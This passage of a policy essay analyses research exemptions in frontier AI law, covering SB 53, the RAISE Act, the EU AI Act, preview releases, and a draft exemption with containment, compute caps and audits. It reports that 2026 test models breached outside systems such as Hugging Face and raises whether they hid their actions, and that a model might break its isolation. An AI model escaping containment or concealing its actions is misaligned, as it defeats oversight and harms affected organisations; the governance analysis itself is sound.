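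SB 53 is weaker on accidents. Arnold and Llerena examined whether it required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach and thought it arguably did not. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was injured in the breach. The fourth category covers deception by a model, but only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and outsiders did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

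The breach probably fell outside the exception for evaluations, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could more easily have argued that the breach did not meet the definition of an incident.

The summaries of internal use could reveal some of what incident reports miss. But LawAI points out that a company has to send only the assessments it chooses to make, so it would have less to disclose if it looked less carefully. LawAI also notes that public information does not show whether OpenAI's unreleased model passed the 10²⁶ threshold. If it did not, SB 53's incident rules would not have applied to it, however dangerous it was. In response to the breach, California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of reportable incidents.

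### New York's exemption for universities

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same words as SB 53, so a testing accident could go unreported under all three laws. RAISE differs from SB 53 in how it treats universities.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they engage in academic research. The exemption depended on how the university used the model, so it would not have covered a commercial chatbot service run by a university.

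The bill also provided that if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient took over the developer's duties. A company therefore could not have a university train a model, buy it outright, and claim that the model was still academic. This worked like an output rule, because the university's exemption did not pass to the buyer.

A licence would have been a harder case. If a university kept some rights and let a company use the model commercially, the transfer clause would not apply, and the company might not count as a developer because it had trained nothing. The university might then lose its exemption, since selling licences is not academic research, but it would have less control than the company over how the model was used. This is mostly theoretical for now, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing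 power for training, which few universities could afford.

The June 2025 bill also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless the use was for training, developing or evaluating models. That exception would have covered much of the internal work that most worries safety researchers, such as using a model to help build its successor.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with language from SB 53. The new rules take effect on 1 January 2027. These exceptions may have changed since the 2025 bill, so a university or company planning to rely on any of them should check the amended text.

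| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE bill of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research exemption | AI built and used only for science; development and testing before release | None in general; narrow exceptions for evaluation | Universities, as far as they do academic research |
| Internal use | Disputed | Covered | Covered, except for training, development and evaluation |
| If the developer transfers the model | Duties apply once someone places it on the EU market | No special rule for research models | Duties pass to a recipient that gets all the rights |

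### "Experimental" and "preview" releases

A company can also release a model to the public and call it unfinished. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, at first for developers and paying subscribers. Within days, anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google had not published a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

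In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on significant new public models, and it made further promises about openness at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback before a full launch. Doshi said Google would publish the card when the model became generally available, and that it had already tested the model for safety.

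Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and two months before general availability, which was sooner than Doshi's explanation implied. By then, however, Google was also charging developers to use the model as a "preview". Critics said the card had too little detail to show what tests Google had done. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

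The label was partly accurate, since Google was collecting feedback and improving the model. But it was a poor reason to delay the safety information, because people who used the free version faced the same risks whether or not Google considered the model finished, much like the drivers who tried Tesla's beta software on public roads. The case does not show abuse of a legal exemption, because the promises were voluntary and left room for argument about when a release counts.

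Such delays also happen with products that aren't labelled "experimental". OpenAI began selling its deep research tool to subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the tool's system card, a similar safety document, about three weeks later. Later in February it released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and published the system card the same day, which shows that such a label doesn't prevent a company from publishing on time.

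Company policies now depend less on these labels. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has called for evaluating every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal agents that are a substantial advance. It makes no exception for previews. Google tells developers that experimental models are generally unsuitable for finished products, but it usually charges for previews and lets customers build products on them. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model as a preview in November 2025. These policies are weaker than a legal duty because companies can change them at any time.

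Calling a model "experimental" should make no difference under the EU AI Act. A company makes a model available on the market when it supplies it for use in a commercial activity, whether or not it charges, so an "experimental" chatbot open to Europeans would count. SB 53 leaves slightly more room for an exemption, because a company could argue that it released a preview mainly to evaluate the model. That argument would be reasonable for a test with 50 invited specialists, but not for an app that millions of people use for their everyday work.

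## Drafting an exemption for frontier AI research

When a developer releases a public preview, regulators at least learn that the model exists. But a developer can also gain a great deal from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) without showing it to anyone outside the company. This makes a research exemption for frontier AI harder to draft than one for whales, medicines or chemicals.

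### How frontier AI differs

In AI, a ban on sales removes much less of the incentive to relabel other work as research than it does in whaling. Japan earned money from whale meat only when someone bought it, but an AI developer benefits as soon as its own engineers use a model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies have for years used their models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data.

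Anyone with access can also copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, at almost no cost. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Officials could match packages of whale meat to individual animals, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copy.

Frontier AI research can also cause harm outside the laboratory, as pathogen experiments can. The models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, so an exemption that lasts until release would have covered those tests.

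One advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that inspectors can measure it, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips whose owners can count the operations. But the count becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. It describes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as near the state of the art in August 2025. That model was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

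A model's danger also depends on how people run it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, which a limit on training does not restrict. A cap on computing would also need adjusting as technology progresses, whereas the chemical treaty's cap has not, because a kilogram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997.

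### What people have proposed

On 30 November 2026 Amodei set out five principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
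- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones.
- An agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

In September, Amodei also suggested limiting the computing used for research meant to make models more capable. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

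Since the first duties begin with training, a developer would gain little by calling an unreleased model a research project. But the waiting period implicitly exempts other research, because it restricts only work that improves future models. A company could avoid the wait by describing that work as safety research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and decides for itself what the rule covers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In Lifland's forecasting model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks, though these estimates are very uncertain.

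David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning large firms would use regulation to keep out rivals. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill classed models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and Sacks predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

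Congress is also considering *The FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill provides for licensed private verifiers, and it counts the computing power used for later modifications to a model as well as for the original training.

The SANDBOX Act, a Senate bill, would instead let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules so they can try out AI products. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* criticises it as broad deregulation presented as a way to promote innovation.

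Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let developers build stronger models within the limit. An international technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to monitor. It could exempt safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the limit, but the United States and China could each veto an exemption. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical treaties.

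In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes letting a company spend at most 15% of its computing power on capability research. Safety research would not count towards the cap, so the proposal depends heavily on how safety research is defined. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that the cap would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that such a cap is about as good as a delay on using new models for AI research, or slightly better, and that combining them would be best.

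### A draft exemption

The draft below assumes a law that places duties like Amodei's on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Smaller projects would need no exemption unless their models showed a listed dangerous ability. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a research project could start without the full outside tests and use its model within the study without a waiting period. No project above 10²⁶ would qualify for the exemption. These figures are illustrative.

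Exempt researchers would still have to protect the model's weights, report accidents and pay for any harm. Amodei takes a similar view of liability, writing in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that complying with AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

No country has tried such an exemption for AI, so the evidence for each part comes mostly from other fields.

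#### Scope by activity and capability

The exemption would cover training and studying a contained model to answer a stated question. Universities, companies and government laboratories would qualify on the same terms. A project of any size would lose the exemption if tests showed its model had a listed dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.

American pathogen policy provides moderate evidence for this approach. The narrow 2017 definition left out EcoHealth's bat viruses, but the broader definition that followed also stopped tuberculosis research. The list of abilities would therefore need worked examples.

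Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities rather than the number of operations used to train them, but they note that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A regulator therefore cannot use capabilities to decide who may start training. It could use the operation count for that decision, then test models during training to decide who may continue.

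#### A research plan fixed in advance

Before training, the team would file its question, its methods, the maximum number of operations and the results that would end the study. It would need approval for any significant change.

The evidence that a plan helps inspectors is fairly strong. The judges in the Antarctic whaling case could compare Japan's catches with its own calculations. False claims for British tax relief fell after the tax authority required a description of each project, though it also hired more inspectors. A plan offers less protection when a study has mixed purposes. Merck had a respectable protocol for its ADVANTAGE trial, and an AI company could write one for almost any training run.

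#### A cap on total computing

The 10²⁶ cap would apply to all the computing that went into a model, including computing used for earlier models it builds on, for failed attempts, and for generating training data. Computing by affiliates, which are companies under common ownership or control, would also count.

The chemical weapons treaty is strong evidence that a cap makes extreme cases easy to judge, and its limit on each country's total makes splitting less useful. The evidence is weaker for AI because a fixed cap would allow stronger models every year. If methods keep improving threefold a year, then in two years 10²⁶ operations will achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁶ today. To keep the ability of permitted models constant, lawmakers would have to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two.

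Counting earlier models could also hurt small firms. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a downloaded model would have to count all the operations that went into it, so Sacks's complaint has some merit. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of older models. The draft could use the same figure, so that an independent company adding less than 10²³ operations in total would not have to count any from earlier models.

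#### No production use

Nobody inside or outside the company could use the model for ordinary work. Staff could have it write code to measure its skill, but could not use that code in any system the company relies on. The model could help train another model only as part of the research plan.

The drug and whaling cases give strong evidence for restricting sales of physical products but little for restricting internal use. The closest precedent for restricting internal use is the American rule that doctors must confirm a new diagnostic kit's results with an established method.

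#### Containment

The team would run the model without internet access, test it only against dummy systems, and require two people to approve any copy of the weights. If the model reached an outside system, the team would have to stop and report within 24 hours, as American pathogen researchers must after an unexpected dangerous result.

The 2026 accidents are strong evidence that the companies' containment was inadequate, but they do not prove that these measures would have prevented them. A capable model might find a flaw in the isolation software, so testers should try to break the containment before the experiment begins.

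#### Outside classification

An official or a licensed verifier would decide whether a project qualified. Japan's whaling permits are strong evidence against letting interested parties decide, and outsiders can check little under the American pathogen framework, where the funder decides.

There is only moderate evidence that outside reviewers would do well. A verifier whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, like the British advisers who earned a share of their clients' tax relief. The regulator should therefore assign the verifier and collect the fee. Verifiers are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals, warns that most of what such a system needs does not exist yet. It adds that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment.

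#### Notice, inspection and random audit

The developer would give 30 days' notice, as drug sponsors do, and could start if the regulator raised no objection. Inspectors could visit at any time and read records of how the developer used all its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all limits on AI research inputs require such records, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

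The regulator would also audit some projects at random. Suppose developers claim the exemption for 40 projects a year, four of the claims are false, and auditors examine ten. They have a 70% chance of picking at least one false claim, but each false claim has only a 25% chance of being picked. The British tax audits are strong evidence that random checks can measure abuse, but judging an AI experiment would be harder than checking a restaurant's claim to have done scientific research.

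#### Expiry unless renewed

Each project's exemption would last one year, and the whole provision would lapse after two unless lawmakers renewed it. When a project's exemption ended, the experiments would stop and the weights would stay locked away until the regulator decided what to do with them. Governments could have set this milder default for the smallpox virus.

The evidence for end dates is moderate, since some copyright exemptions lapsed but the ozone treaty's laboratory exemption never did.

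#### Loss of the exemption on transfer

The exemption would end before the developer sold, shared or published the weights, and any recipient would take on the full duties. It would also end if anyone used the model's answers to train a model outside the study. Approved testers could still examine the model on the developer's premises.

The precedents for controlling transfers of a model are weak. New York's 2025 bill would have passed a developer's duties to the buyer of a model, but nobody has tested that clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids countries from passing on Schedule 1 chemicals they have imported, but the stock checks that can reveal a missing chemical wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model file.

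### How the draft handles gaming

| Kind of gaming | Main defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pretext | Research plan, outside classification and chip records | A company could run a cheap study as cover |
| Mixed purposes | Ban on production use | Knowledge from the study can still improve products |
| Drift | Checks on where the model's output goes, and an end date | Staff may use the model for weeks before a check |
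| Splitting | One total for related models and affiliates | Partners may hide their connection |
| Seeking looser rules | Coverage of affiliates abroad | Independent foreign companies remain outside |

Research with mixed purposes is the hardest to draft an exemption for. A team that studies how a model reasons may learn how to make it reason better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the rules Gan tested, committing computing power to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside unless that research also advances capability.

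Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would treat doubtful cases as capability research because they think wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI. They would also disregard work that uses little computing power. Both rules would suit the draft, though some genuine safety projects would lose the exemption.

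### A split training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the cap. It divides the work among three companies in its group, and each files a research plan. The parent trains a general model. Two subsidiaries each train a copy of it further, one on computer code and the other on mathematics. The developer then merges the two specialised models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing power.

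| Model | New operations | Total including earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| General | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Code | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Mathematics | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Merged | almost none | 2 × 10²⁶ |

If officials looked only at new operations, all three plans would pass. Under the draft, both subsidiaries' plans exceed the cap before they start, so the regulator can refuse them without predicting the merger. The merged model's total counts the general model once. Adding the two subsidiaries' totals would count it twice and give 2.8 × 10²⁶.

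The subsidiaries might hide where their models came from. An auditor could check the training records, because a model trained from scratch makes many more errors at first than one that builds on an earlier model. The chips would also be hard to hide. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about the H100, a common AI chip, the whole job would occupy 20,000 chips for about 117 days, however many companies shared it.

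Auditors would need to examine the largest runs individually, because company-wide records would not be enough on their own. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the full version of the AI Futures Project's proposal, estimates that strong audits could limit the error in a company's account of its computing to about 6%. For a company that performs 2 × 10²⁷ operations a year, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to hide a run above the cap. Inspectors at large plutonium plants have the same problem.

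Now suppose the developer escapes notice and its engineers have the merged model write code, saying that they are testing its skill. In the first month it proposes 5,000 changes, and they add 4,000 to the software that trains the company's next model. The model was in production from the first accepted change, because the engineers used its code in a working system. An auditor doesn't have to decide what they intended. They could have scored all 5,000 changes, discarded them, and learned much the same about the model's skill.

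The relabelling inequality shows what it would take to deter the company. Suppose avoiding the tests and the wait is worth $400 million, the false research plans cost $5 million, and the penalty is $500 million. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the scheme has an expected cost of $105 million, which leaves the company $295 million ahead on average. The scheme loses money only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 79%, a detection rate few regulators achieve. Lawmakers could deter the company more effectively by also taking away the gain, requiring it to remove the code and apply a longer waiting period to any model trained with that code.

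### A lighter tier for outside safety researchers

Most outside safety researchers test models that companies already offer rather than train frontier models themselves. For instance, they look for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Requiring research plans and inspections would burden them for little benefit. They mainly need protection from lawsuits and from companies that close their accounts for breaking the terms of use.

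Researchers who test AI models have only partial legal protection in the United States. The Copyright Office's 2024 interpretation of the ban on breaking digital locks favours them, but it applies only to that law. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer fraud. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or deception.

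In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A company could withdraw such a promise, so a law would be more dependable. It could protect researchers who met four conditions:

- They use their own accounts, and personal data only with consent.
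- They stop if they reach someone else's data or systems.
- They report serious flaws to the developer and the regulator, and wait up to 90 days before publishing details that would help an attacker.
- They do not sell the flaw or demand money to keep it secret.

Researchers would not have to apply in advance, and a company that sued would have to prove that the researcher had broken a condition. The copyright exemption for security research, which sets similar conditions, is moderate evidence for this design, but nobody has measured how often people abuse it. The risk from abuse is fairly low because these researchers can do only what an ordinary customer can. Researchers who need the model's weights or a version without safeguards would work under the stricter rules.

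### Objections

#### The burden on universities

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) shows how rules written for companies can affect academics. Machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models. The EU's scientific exemption may not cover publication, because offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. Researchers would then have duties that they lack the time, money and expertise to meet.

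The draft avoids most of this by setting its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a university with that many would need 20 years to reach the threshold. Its models would therefore fall outside the law unless they had a listed dangerous ability. The few universities that train larger models would have to go through the same steps as companies. They would also have to meet the full duties before publishing the weights, which would hinder open science.

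#### Delay to safety research

Delays like those in British tax checks and American pathogen research could hold up work that makes AI safer. The draft limits this risk by letting a project start after 30 days unless the regulator objects. Studies of models that have already passed the outside tests would need no exemption. The regulator should also have independent scientists re-examine a sample of its refusals.

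#### Leaks to inspectors

AI companies worry that inspectors will pass secrets to rivals or foreign governments. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors could examine data only under supervision and could not take it away, and the site would log their access. This would help protect weights and data, but inspectors could still remember training methods, so they should have to wait before joining a competitor. The risk is probably tolerable, since Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

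#### Work moving abroad

Uber moved its test cars to Arizona after California stopped them, and AI developers could move their research too. If the rules covered affiliates abroad, a company couldn't escape them through a subsidiary, but independent foreign rivals would still be exempt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to steal or learn from. That helps only while the Chinese companies are behind. If they caught up, the United States would need an agreement with China.

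#### Capture by large firms

Sacks is right that fixed costs hurt small companies more. A $5 million compliance bill is 0.05% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but 25% for one that sells $20 million. His criticism is strongest for firms that adapt existing models, and the 10²³ allowance is meant to protect those firms. It is weaker for companies that train their own frontier models, because a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $56 million at $2 an hour per chip, and a company that can afford that can probably pay for an audit. Exempting small firms entirely would go too far because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also see risks in small models that people can download and modify.

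### The case for no exemption

Some proposals would leave frontier developers with no research exemption. Westover and Sheffield observe that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability research. Officials could apply it easily, and companies would gain nothing by renaming their work. Westover and Sheffield still prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety research and outsiders can keep using the models.

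Some people have also called for stopping certain AI development altogether. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiations with China. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would bring comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

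The case for no exemption is stronger for AI than for most research. A frontier developer has the scientists and data to make a commercial project look like a study, and it may gain hundreds of millions of dollars by doing so. There are also so few frontier developers that a regulator could review each frontier project individually. In chemistry, a general exemption saves officials a lot of work because there are thousands of laboratories.

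The main argument for an exemption is that some safety studies need the newest models, which only their developers have. A 60-to-90-day ban on all use of a new model would delay those studies too. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting large frontier developers only from the waiting period, and only for safety studies that an outsider has approved. These developers would still have to complete the risk assessments and outside tests. Smaller developers and universities could use the full draft exemption.

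That compromise would bring back the distinction between institutions that the draft tries to avoid. A large developer could pay a university to train the model and then use the results. To prevent this, a project should count as the developer's own if the developer pays for most of it or gets the results before others do.
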